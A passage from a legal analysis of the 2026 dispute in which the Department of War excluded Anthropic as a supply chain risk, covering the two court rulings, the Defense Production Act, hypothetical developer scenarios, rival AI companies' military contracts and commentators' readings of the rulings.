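Debarment is poorly suited to a developer that refuses a clause. It depends on whether a contractor is honest and able to do what it has promised, and a developer that openly declines a term it does not intend to honor is being honest. Lin cited the debarment rules as protections that would lose their force if the Department could label any difficult supplier a supply chain risk. She did not say that the Department could have debarred Anthropic under them.

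Section 4713 is quicker because the agency does not have to prove misconduct. The agency head makes one written determination naming the kinds of purchasing action it covers, and the agency can then take all of them. In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), four technology trade groups argued that the Department had effectively debarred Anthropic without the process debarment requires, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion.

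Section 4713 still limits exclusions. An exclusion covers only the agency that imposes it, and the agency head must review each determination every year. The exclusion must also be necessary to protect national security. The Department of War can claim that necessity more easily than an agency that wants a chatbot for routine work such as summarizing grant applications.

### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

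On February 24, Hegseth raised the alternative of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic sell. The 1950 law lets the president require a company to accept orders necessary for national defense and to fill them before its other orders. A company that willfully disobeys commits a crime. Congress grants most of these powers for limited periods, so a future threat would also depend on whether Congress had renewed them.

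The Act clearly lets the government have its orders filled first, but it is much less clear that the government can also choose the terms of sale. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may generally reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", as long as the supplier treats its customers alike. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were established terms because the Department's usage policy had always contained them. The government could have answered that the phrase refers to terms like price and delivery, or that Anthropic's terms were not regular because it had relaxed many other restrictions for national security customers.

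The regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. That would help a developer more if the government demanded a new version of a model with its safeguards trained out than if it wanted an existing model but refused to sign the usage policy. Hegseth's demand was closer to the second case.

Hegseth never used the Act, so neither court had to decide any of this. Lin mentioned the threat to use it only as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage, and her reasoning does not make such a threat unlawful. An agency that used the Act without also calling the supplier a saboteur would avoid the contradiction she relied on.

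The government can also pressure a developer without buying anything from it. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lin's August order does not mention export controls, which rest on separate laws from the procurement rules.

### Six hypothetical cases

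The predictions in the table apply the reasoning of Lin and of the D.C. Circuit majority to a hypothetical company, and they assume that both rulings stand. The company sells the Army a model that analyzes drone images, but it will not let the Army use the model to select targets.

| What happens | Applying Lin's reasoning | Applying the D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The company refuses privately and loses the contract | Lawful | Lawful |
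| It also criticizes the government and loses only the contract | Depends on whether the Army would have ended the contract anyway | Probably lawful |
| The government then bars it from all federal work | Unlawful without notice, or if officials acted because of the criticism | Not addressed; other D.C. Circuit decisions favor notice |
| The Department excludes it under Section 4713 | Lin would have no jurisdiction | Probably lawful |
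| It trains the limit into the model | Not sabotage if the company disclosed it | Strong grounds for exclusion |
| It keeps remote control of the model | Not enough by itself for a Section 3252 designation | Even stronger grounds for exclusion |

Suppose the Army asks for an "any lawful use" clause, a company explains its refusal in an email to the Army and tells nobody else, and the Army ends the contract. The company would almost certainly lose a lawsuit. Under Lin's reasoning, the First Amendment protects the explanation, but the company would need evidence that the Army ended the contract because of it. The Army can say it ended the contract because the company refused the clause, which Hegseth has required in every AI contract.

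A due process claim would not help much either. The company has lost one customer but can still compete for other federal work, and nobody has publicly called it dangerous. It might claim a property interest in the rest of its contract, but Lin did not decide whether Anthropic had such an interest, and the usual remedy for a broken contract is money.

Suppose the chief executive also publishes an article attacking the clause, and the Army ends the contract a week later. The Army has used only its power as a customer, so even under Lin's approach a court would apply the balancing test for contractors. The company has spoken about a public issue, but its refusal of the clause still weakens its case.

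In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a new teacher dress code and had also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court held that the board could win by showing that it would have let him go even if he had not contacted the station. Otherwise, an employee with a poor record could protect his job by saying something controversial. Similarly, if a developer criticizes the government, the government can still end the developer's contract if it would have done so anyway.

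The best evidence would be how the Army treated another supplier that refused the same clause without saying so publicly. If the Army kept that supplier, the critic has a strong case. If it dropped both, the critic probably loses, unless officials wrote that they were acting because of the article.

This is also where a new case would differ most from Anthropic's. Lin relied on the two years when the Department accepted the usage limits without complaint. A company that signs its first contract after January 2026 has no such history, and the Department can say it applies a written rule to everyone. The D.C. Circuit majority would be even more likely to attribute the termination to the refusal.

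A company's right to criticize the government is less disputed than the evidence needed to enforce that right. The day after Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) objected to the result in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president. He had also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, but he accepted that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business."

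The company has a stronger case if the administration then tells every agency to stop using its products. Lin treated such a ban as an exercise of sovereign power, so the government would not get the leeway it has as a customer. The ban would also take away the company's right to be considered for federal contracts, which the government cannot do without giving it notice and a chance to respond. A company that had never criticized anyone could make this due process argument too, but it would have no retaliation claim based on public criticism.

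The September ruling did not cover a government-wide ban, but older D.C. Circuit law favors the developer. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the military denied contracts to a dairy company after an audit raised doubts about its integrity, without telling it first. The court held that the company was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. *Hesai* applied a similar principle to the Department's list of Chinese military companies. To impose a lawful ban, the government would need a genuine reason and a fair procedure. A dispute over one clause in an Army contract seems a poor reason for the Department of Agriculture to stop using an image model.

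If the Department instead excludes the company under Section 4713, the September ruling controls, even for the company's constitutional challenges to the exclusion.

A developer could still try to distinguish itself from Anthropic. The majority relied on tasks that Claude had refused and on the dispute over an overseas operation. The Department would have less evidence against a company that has never questioned a mission and whose model has never refused an Army request. But the majority was also worried about future versions of a model, which weakens this argument because any developer can train its next model differently. A civilian agency would probably be easier to beat than the Department, because the agency would have to explain why national security required the exclusion.

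The two rulings differ most when the company trains the limit into the model. If the model itself refuses to select targets, the company might even sign an "any lawful use" clause, because the clause would permit the Army to use the model for targeting without promising that the model can do it. The Army would need a separate performance guarantee for that.

Under Lin's reading of Section 3252, the most important factor is whether the company told the Army about the refusal. A disclosed refusal is a product feature that the buyer can test and reject, while a hidden one is much closer to the covert sabotage that Congress had in mind, even if the company hid it for moral reasons. Under the majority's reading of Section 4713, the company has manipulated the product whether or not it disclosed the refusal. Disclosure could even help the Department, because it would no longer have to prove that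 the restriction exists.

The Army can test fairly easily whether a model has been trained to refuse a specific task. It will find it harder to predict how a model trained on a general principle, such as respect for privacy, will apply that principle in a situation nobody tested. A commander can reasonably object to a tool that might decline a lawful task for the first time during an operation.

Finally, suppose the company runs the model on its own servers, where it can see the Army's requests, change the model or turn it off. Many commercial AI services work this way, and the arrangement appeals to developers with usage limits because they could detect and stop violations. Anthropic had no such power over Claude Gov.

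Lin might still reject a Section 3252 designation. She wrote that many defense technology vendors could update their systems to introduce unwanted functions, so that ability alone does not make a supplier an adversary. But much of the rest of her reasoning would be weaker. Michael's fear that a supplier could interfere during an operation would no longer be a misunderstanding. Testing a model before installation would not protect the Army from later changes. If the company threatened to shut off the model, the government could also plausibly claim that it had no time to give notice.

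The D.C. Circuit majority would readily apply Section 4713 to a developer that turns off its product, because the section covers the risk that someone will "deny" or "disrupt" a product's use, and turning it off does both. Thayer made a broader version of this argument, objecting to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of an important system. That objection is persuasive when the developer can turn off the model, but it is overstated for Claude Gov, because Anthropic had reserved only a contractual right and had no practical control.

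### Drafting limits, keeping records and speaking

A developer therefore faces a trade-off between limits it can enforce and limits that look safe to the government. A purely contractual limit is the easiest to defend in court, but the developer may never learn of a violation. Training and remote control make a limit more effective but also give the Department better grounds for exclusion. Careful contract wording can reduce this conflict but can't remove it.

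The contract can bar the developer from accessing the model remotely or changing it after delivery, and require the agency's approval before a new version replaces an old one. It can also commit the developer to keep supplying the model for a fixed period if the parties fall out. A binding promise would be stronger than Anthropic's informal offers to help with a transition, because the Department mainly feared what the company might do after the relationship broke down.

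Exceptions need particular care, as the dispute over Anthropic's supposed "approval role" showed. Even a generous exception can look like a veto if the developer has to grant it during a mission. A contract could define the exceptions in advance and let a named government official decide whether one applies, with a report to the developer afterward. The developer would give up some control but would no longer be part of the chain of command.

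A developer that trains restrictions into a model should list the ones it knows about and give the agency tests for them. The list may help the government show that a restriction exists, but hiding the restriction would be worse for the developer under either statute, and the developer would lose its best argument under Lin's ruling.

The contract should also cover changes in government policy. In August 2025 the Department published a guide to help its contracting officers buy rights in military AI systems and avoid problems that had delayed earlier purchases. Within five months it was disputing such rights with Anthropic, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* concludes that the Department's strategy was conflicted. A developer can't prevent a new secretary from demanding new terms, but the contract can set out in advance how either side may leave it.

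Good records helped Anthropic most where they showed what it had said privately. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its understanding of its models and were "not second-guessing" the Department's military expertise. Emails like this helped persuade Lin that Anthropic had not bullied the Department in private.

An Anthropic executive's question about the overseas operation shows what can happen without a good record. Lin could not tell whether the executive was asking about law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Department, before any punishment, that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but the D.C. Circuit majority still cited the episode as a reason for the Department's uncertainty. A developer with a question about a mission should ask it through an agreed contact at the agency and write down both the question and the answer.

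The same applies to internal messages, because they may leak. In a memo to employees on February 27, Amodei called a rival's reported safety arrangement with the Department "safety theater" and accused both the rival and the Department of lying. The government cited the leaked memo in court. Lin gave it little weight because the published report was dated March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, and she saw no sign that officials had known about the memo earlier. If it had leaked before Hegseth signed, the government could have cited it as one reason for losing trust in Anthropic.

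Developers should also tell the agency, early and directly, what access they have to a deployed model. An agency with that explanation on file will find it harder to claim later that it feared something the developer could not do.

Deciding whether to speak publicly is harder. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that the September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Department. Their caution would be understandable, since publicity can anger officials and the D.C. Circuit may attribute whatever those officials do next to the refused clause.

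But a developer that never criticizes the government gives up most of the retaliation claim that won Anthropic its broadest protection in San Francisco. It keeps its procedural rights and can still argue that a statute does not apply to it. For a company that expects to lose only one contract, that may be enough, and a quiet exit is probably safer. A company that fears a wider punishment has more reason to explain itself publicly, preferably before any deadline and in the same terms it uses with the agency. If officials then retaliate, the company can more easily show what they were reacting to.

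## How have other AI developers responded?

OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreed to let the Department of War use their models for any lawful purpose, the term Anthropic refused. OpenAI reached its deal within hours of the February 27 directives, but told the government it opposed labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Microsoft asked Lin to suspend the label and signed its own deal less than two months later. Some Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic in court on their own behalf. All known changes to rivals' terms came before the August ruling.

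### OpenAI's agreement

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced late on February 27 that the company would put its models on the Department's classified network. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), he said the agreement reflected principles that prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force". These principles sounded much like Anthropic's two limits. The next day, OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The published wording was looser than Altman's summary.

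The contract lets the Department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It provides that the models will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, a regulation or Department policy requires human control. The clause does not restrict that use where no such rule exists. Anthropic's limit did not depend on the law or the Department's policy.

The surveillance clause had a similar gap at first. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but existing legal authorities defined what counted as unconstrained. Amodei had objected that those authorities already let the government buy Americans' data without a warrant.

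OpenAI and the Department added stronger language to their agreement on March 2, after what The Intercept (2026) described as widespread criticism. The amendment bars the Department from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman apologized for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal.

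The amendment brought OpenAI much closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance. But it covers only intentional surveillance, while Amodei had also worried that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

On the day OpenAI published the amendment, Michael wrote the memo in which he counted Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law as a security risk. Buying Americans' data is often legal, so the Department had apparently just accepted a term stricter than the law from OpenAI. The Department could answer that OpenAI had first agreed to "all lawful purposes", that the new clause opens by referring to applicable law, and that Anthropic's limit on weapons was still in dispute. Even so, the amendment makes it harder to argue that a limit is dangerous simply because it goes beyond the law.

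OpenAI says its main protection is technical. It runs its models only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone's onboard computer). It also runs and can update its own safety software, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI argued that these measures make its limits more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract, and it criticized other labs for relying mainly on usage policies.

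That arrangement gives OpenAI far more practical power than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts or alter a model it had delivered, while OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over safety software that runs while the military is using the model. If the Department really feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation, it should have worried more about OpenAI's terms than Anthropic's. The most likely reason it didn't is that OpenAI had signed the clause, which made interference seem less likely. This fits the D.C. Circuit's view that Anthropic's refusal of the term led to its exclusion, but fits less well with the government's claim that Anthropic's technology posed a special danger.

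In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called OpenAI's deal "safety theater." He wrote the memo on February 27, before OpenAI had published any contract language and before the March amendment, so it is a poor guide to the final terms. OpenAI was more conciliatory in public. It said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and that it had asked the Department to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to settle with Anthropic.

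In September, contract documents showed that the Department had asked OpenAI for a special version of its models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Such a version would turn down military requests as rarely as possible. OpenAI said it rejected that language, and the signed contract does not contain it.

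Harlow had told Lin that the Department never asked Anthropic for a special model. That can be true even though the Department asked OpenAI for one. But the request to OpenAI makes the broader free speech argument, about forcing a developer to retrain its model, less hypothetical. OpenAI was able to refuse, so the Department was bargaining with it rather than compelling it.

### Google's agreement

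In late April, Google amended a contract so that the Department could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google has not published the text. Most of what the public knows about it comes from The Information, a technology news site whose reporting other outlets have summarized.

Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the two sides agreed the Department should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no veto over how the Department uses the models. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

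Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the company's models for certain kinds of mass surveillance. He reads Google's contract as requiring the company to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He cautioned that OpenAI had published a smaller portion of its contract, so other provisions might undermine its assurances.

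Google's deal therefore addresses the D.C. Circuit majority's main concern, which was restrictions trained into a model, but the published parts of OpenAI's deal do not.

Google's public position sounds closer to Anthropic's. A spokesperson told Axios that the company supports a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google could still sign a contract that lets the Department decide whether to allow those uses.

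In February, Google also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. The Department still signed the classified deal with Google two months later, a rare example of a leading developer declining a military project without losing other work. The case differs from Anthropic's, though, because Google declined to build a new product, while Anthropic tried to restrict what the Department did with a product it was already using. Google also had no public dispute with officials about the drones, so the episode cannot show whether refusing work or speaking publicly matters more to officials.

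### xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Less is public about the other companies' terms. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to put its Grok models on classified systems by February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. That helps explain why Hegseth could tell Amodei that other vendors had raised no such concerns.

On May 1 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced classified agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. All eight agreed to "lawful operational use". The announcement included no contract language and did not mention surveillance or autonomous weapons.

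Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth on July 6 to ask for the full terms. She asked whether all eight companies had the same contract and whether the Department had made any of them an offer it had not made to Anthropic (Warren, 2026). The second question matters for the lawsuits because an offer made only to Anthropic's rivals would suggest that officials objected to the company and not just to its limits. Warren also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way.

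A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit has since produced more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, which Biddle (2026) described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Most concern the July 2025 agreements, worth up to $200 million each, under which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were to build prototypes for the military. By September 8 the government had released only one contract for work on classified networks, OpenAI's. Nobody outside the government and the companies can yet check whether xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia obtained any limits.

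### Employees who sided with Anthropic

On March 9, the day Anthropic sued, a group of engineers and researchers at Google and OpenAI asked Lin for permission to file a brief supporting the company. Gizmodo counted 37 signatories, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. They were acting in their personal capacities (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google*, 2026), so the brief doesn't show what either company thought. The signatories warned that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness" (Fortune, 2026).

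Employees had less success changing what their own companies signed. Hours before news of Google's classified AI deal with the Pentagon broke, more than 560 people at the company published an open letter urging its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter had about 1,000 signatures a week later. Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

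In 2018, by contrast, a staff revolt led Google to give up Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage with AI. Current and former employees said tech workers have since lost much of their leverage. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, pointed to layoffs and tighter control of internal communication. Google could now point out that its competitors had signed similar terms and that refusing them carried legal and business risks, as Anthropic's treatment had shown.

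Some OpenAI employees also objected to the company's deal, and at least one senior employee resigned. The company strengthened its surveillance language within days, but customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the employees influenced the change.

### Microsoft's brief and the trade associations

On March 10, Microsoft (2026) filed in its own name, asking Lin to suspend the Section 3252 designation for existing contracts. It had a direct commercial interest because it builds Claude into products it sells to the Department. Its lawyers pointed out that the Department gave itself six months to stop using Claude but made the designation effective immediately for contractors. They warned that Microsoft and others would have to review their contracts, rebuild products and possibly seek waivers during active military operations.

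The company limited its support for Anthropic. It did not argue that the government had violated the First Amendment, and it stressed its support for the military. But it said that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or "start a war without human control". The second position is much narrower than Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare, because it does not cover weapons that pick their own targets in a war already under way.

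Microsoft's lawyers also cited OpenAI's deal as a sign that negotiation could work. Microsoft's own agreement in May was therefore consistent with its brief. The company had objected to using a security label in a contract dispute, but had not promised to refuse the Department's terms.

Four trade associations filed briefs in both courts: TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). They described the harm most fully in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit on April 22. They reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and explained why contractors could not easily switch to another model. Many contractors use Claude to write and test software, and once that code is part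 of a product, a company may be unable to tell which lines Claude wrote.

Contractors therefore had to ask whether they were selling Claude to the Department and also, in the associations' words, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" Replacing Claude would take some of the associations' members at least six months of development and model training.

The Department's March 6 removal order gave contractors 180 days to certify in writing that they had complied, but the associations said contracting officers were demanding action within days or weeks. Only the Department's chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". Some members could not tell whether Hegseth's broader boycott was still coming, or whether a cloud company that hosts Claude alongside dozens of other models could keep offering it to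 civilian customers.

The associations did not name an affected company or put a figure on any loss, and a judge could not test their account as she could a sworn declaration. Their brief is less independent of Microsoft's than it looks, because the same law firm, Crowell & Moring, wrote both. But much of their account follows from the Department's own orders, and it is consistent with Anthropic's evidence of worried customers.

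The associations also feared similar treatment. They argued that companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk if an agency can turn a dispute over commercial terms into a security designation. They also made a free speech argument, claiming that the exclusion threatened their members' expression because those members build Claude, an expressive product, into what they sell. Microsoft had avoided that argument, and neither court adopted it. The argument about business risk fared better. Lin cited the industry's brief in March, and TechNet says she cited its core arguments again in August.

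### Reactions to the two rulings

CCIA welcomed the August ruling the same day. In *Tech Industry Encouraged by California Federal Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026), CCIA president Matt Schruers said the case mattered to "anyone doing business with the U.S. government" and that officials should use supply chain designations with proper procedure, not "as punishment for a difference of views".

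TechNet president Linda Moore said the decision gave the technology sector the "certainty" it needed to keep supplying the government. That was optimistic even then, because the Section 4713 exclusion was still in force and the D.C. Circuit had not yet ruled on it.

TechNet and CCIA, together with the two other associations that signed their briefs, represent hundreds of companies. Their statements do not show what any one member thought. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon or Nvidia commented on the August ruling themselves. OpenAI opposed the label in February, before either court had ruled.

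An Anthropic spokesperson said the company welcomed the decision and remained focused on "working productively with the government" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’*). Two weeks later, at a defense industry conference, Michael dismissed the ruling, accused Anthropic of shopping for a favorable court, and called the Washington case "the more important one" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The accusation is only partly fair, because Anthropic could not have brought the whole dispute to the D.C. Circuit.

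CCIA's tone changed on September 25, when Schruers said the D.C. Circuit's ruling "should alarm any government contractor" (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). He complained that the majority accepted that the government may not punish speech but then dismissed officials' public denunciations of Anthropic.

A week later Burke Kappler, a lawyer at CCIA, examined the definitions behind the ruling. The majority had taken "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", without requiring bad intent. Kappler worried that this reading could turn the 2018 law from a defense against foreign espionage into a way to force vendors to change their terms.

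Software companies have good reason to share that concern, since nearly all of them license their products with restrictions. To exclude a company over a standard license, the Department would still have to find that the restriction created a significant national security risk, and the majority also relied on past incidents involving Claude. But the ruling gives the Department a credible threat in negotiations, and a vendor might give in without going to court.

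### Have developers changed their terms since August?

There is little sign that other AI developers have responded to the ruling. OpenAI added its surveillance language in March, Google signed in April, and the Department announced its eight agreements in May, all before the ruling. Any later change could easily have gone unnoticed because most contracts for classified work are still secret.

The August ruling also gave rivals little reason to reopen their deals. It left in place the Department's rule requiring "any lawful use" clauses, so a company that asked for new limits could still lose the contract. After September, the company would also have to consider the risk of exclusion under Section 4713. A developer might reasonably conclude from the two rulings that it may criticize the clause in public as long as it accepts the clause in its contract.

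Meanwhile, the Department kept replacing Claude. On September 10, two weeks after Lin's ruling, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said it had been a mistake to depend on a single model, whoever made it. That is a good reason to use several suppliers, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not be one of them.

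Michael also claimed that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he is hardly neutral, having led the failed negotiations. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official mainly blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, where users could not build AI agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison is not a fair test of the Department's new models.

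Anthropic appears to have kept both limits. It could probably have improved its chances of returning to military work by accepting the clause, but in October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to overturn the exclusion instead.

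## How have commentators read the ruling?

Commentators mostly agree that Lin's order lets the government stop buying Claude but bars it from going far beyond that to punish Anthropic for criticizing it. They disagree about whether the August ruling protects a developer's right to refuse a military use or only its right to talk about the refusal. The order better supports the second reading, although Lin's interpretation of Section 3252 also gives a refusal some protection. Supporters of the government complain that she undervalued the military's need for dependable suppliers, and several lawyers doubt that the ruling changed much in practice.

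Most of this commentary appeared in the four weeks before September 25, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 exclusion in a second case. Commentators writing then knew that case was pending, but not that Anthropic would lose it.

### Did Lin protect a right to refuse?

Open Magazine's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment* (2026), published in India soon after the August ruling, makes the broadest claim. It concludes that the court "protected the company's right to draw its two red lines". Read alone, this suggests that Anthropic may keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons whatever the government wants. But the article also explains that Lin did not make the Pentagon accept the limits, give Anthropic a constitutional right to supply the military, or settle whether a private company can tell a military how to fight.

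The claim is true in a limited sense. A seller can normally decline terms it dislikes without going to court. Anthropic needed a court because officials had responded with a government-wide ban and a boycott, and Lin made refusing much less damaging by blocking both. But she ruled for Anthropic on the First Amendment claim because officials had acted in response to its criticism, so a company that had refused without criticizing anyone could not count on the same result.

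The best support for the magazine's reading is in Lin's discussion of Section 3252. She wrote in her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that a technology vendor does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms", even if the Department starts to doubt the vendor. This reasoning covers the refusal itself, so it would help a developer that had never spoken publicly. But she was interpreting only one statute, which Congress could amend, and the D.C. Circuit has since let the Department use Section 4713 against the same refusal.

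To recognize a constitutional right to refuse, a court would also have to accept that a developer's safeguards are themselves expression, so punishing the developer for keeping them is retaliation for speech. *Does the First Amendment protect Anthropic from Hegseth*, a forum post, set out this argument before either ruling. Free speech groups urged Lin to adopt a similar theory, but she did not.

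Some of Anthropic's supporters even describe the government's motive in a way that would have hurt the company in court. On August 28, *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* (2026), a post on the technology blog Techdirt, welcomed "another significant win" and said Hegseth had declared Anthropic a risk because it would not agree to his "dangerously unethical demands". This is a hostile version of the government's own explanation, that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. If the government had proved that, Anthropic would have lost its retaliation claim.

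Open Magazine also understated Lin's protection for speaking, though this mistake was smaller than its overstatement of her protection for refusing. It correctly wrote that the First Amendment does not require the government to reward its critics with contracts, but a reader could easily conclude that officials may cancel a critic's contract for any reason. Lin rejected that idea when she wrote that the government has no argument for ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

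### A ruling about speech

EFF, which had backed Anthropic in court, read the ruling more narrowly on September 1. It noted that Lin had left open whether usage limits are themselves protected speech.

EFF departed from this reading near the end of its statement, where it praised the ruling for recognizing the danger of punishing a company for critical speech "and for refusing to allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance". Lin did not separately find that the First Amendment forbids punishment for the refusal.

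In *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, published on September 3, Jones Walker lawyers Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) described the protection more precisely. They wrote that speech about the limits of military and surveillance AI keeps its protection even when it is also a negotiating position. This follows from Lin's reliance on the Supreme Court's union fees case and her decision to count what Amodei had told Hegseth in person. The government may still act on the position itself, for example by rejecting the company's bid.

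The lawyers called the decision the "clearest limit yet" on government reprisals against technology vendors that speak out. They may well be right, but a district court's opinion does not bind other judges, who could decline to apply the same limit.

Law professor Michael Dorf had anticipated much of this in March, when he argued that punishing a company for declining to take part in something is not automatically punishing it for speech. He stressed in Dorf on Law that he was answering only the legal question, not questions of policy or "basic decency." This distinction explains some of the disagreement among Anthropic's supporters. A supporter can think that officials behaved badly by punishing a refusal and still accept that the First Amendment does not forbid it.

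Clay Calvert, who writes about free speech for the American Enterprise Institute, focused more on what officials had done wrong. In April he wrote that Trump and Hegseth were being "hoisted on their own petard" by their posts. On September 17, after the final judgment, he criticized both the "flimsy allegations" of a security threat and the attacks on social media in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026).

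His September version is closer to the order. The posts were important evidence of retaliation, but Lin also ruled that the Department had no specific reason to suspect sabotage and had given Anthropic no chance to respond. Under her reasoning, a politely worded designation based on the same four-page memo would still have been unlawful, so officials would fix only part of the problem by posting less.

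### The military's need for a dependable supplier

On August 28, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected to the ruling, though he agreed with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". He argued that she had discounted what the military must be able to demand from a company whose AI it relies on. In his view, a developer cannot expect the benefits of becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

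The institute had made a similar argument to the D.C. Circuit in the spring. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, summarized its position as warning that private companies should not "dictate the terms of war" to the government. The institute also argued that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage.

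Open Magazine explained the same worry more fully, although it sympathized with Anthropic. The army can use a rifle without further help from its manufacturer, but an advanced AI system may need updates, technical assistance and safety adjustments for as long as the military uses it. If every contractor applied its own moral code, one might refuse a surveillance operation, another might refuse to support a particular war, and a third might block its product in a country it considered the aggressor. Unelected companies could then limit an elected government's options.

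This is a good reason for the military to choose its suppliers carefully, which Lin left it free to do, but it does not justify measures as broad as the two directives. The objection is stronger during a changeover, because the Department could not replace Claude immediately and gave itself six months to do so. However, needing Claude for those six months also gave the Department a reason to stay on working terms with Anthropic.

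Thayer's point about becoming embedded also leaves out that Anthropic set its two limits before the military depended on Claude, and that the Department later asked to change the original terms. The Department can reasonably answer that it needs more freedom to use a product as it comes to rely on it. That supports renegotiating the terms, which the two sides were still doing by email on March 4.

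As for the veto, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the two usage limits. Thayer could reply that a usage limit is already a kind of veto, because it rules out some lawful operations in advance. The disagreement is then about whether a restriction that both sides accepted in a contract counts as a veto.

A bigger problem with Thayer's objection, as a criticism of Lin's legal reasoning, is that Section 3252 is about adversaries who may sabotage or subvert a system, which does not describe a supplier that is honest but hard to depend on. The argument did much better under Section 4713, which has broader wording. Thayer wrote that the D.C. Circuit would now decide the question, and four weeks later its majority held that Section 4713 requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's conclusion that Claude's continued use presented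 a "statutorily covered national-security risk".

Some conservative commentators overstated the government's victory. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, published on the blog Legal Insurrection on September 26, Eastman (2026) wrote that the court had affirmed Hegseth's "central point", which she described as the principle that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. But Lin had accepted that principle too, and Anthropic had not asked either court to make the military keep using Claude. The D.C. Circuit more specifically allowed the government to keep Claude out of its contractors' military work as well as its own.

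### The administration's response

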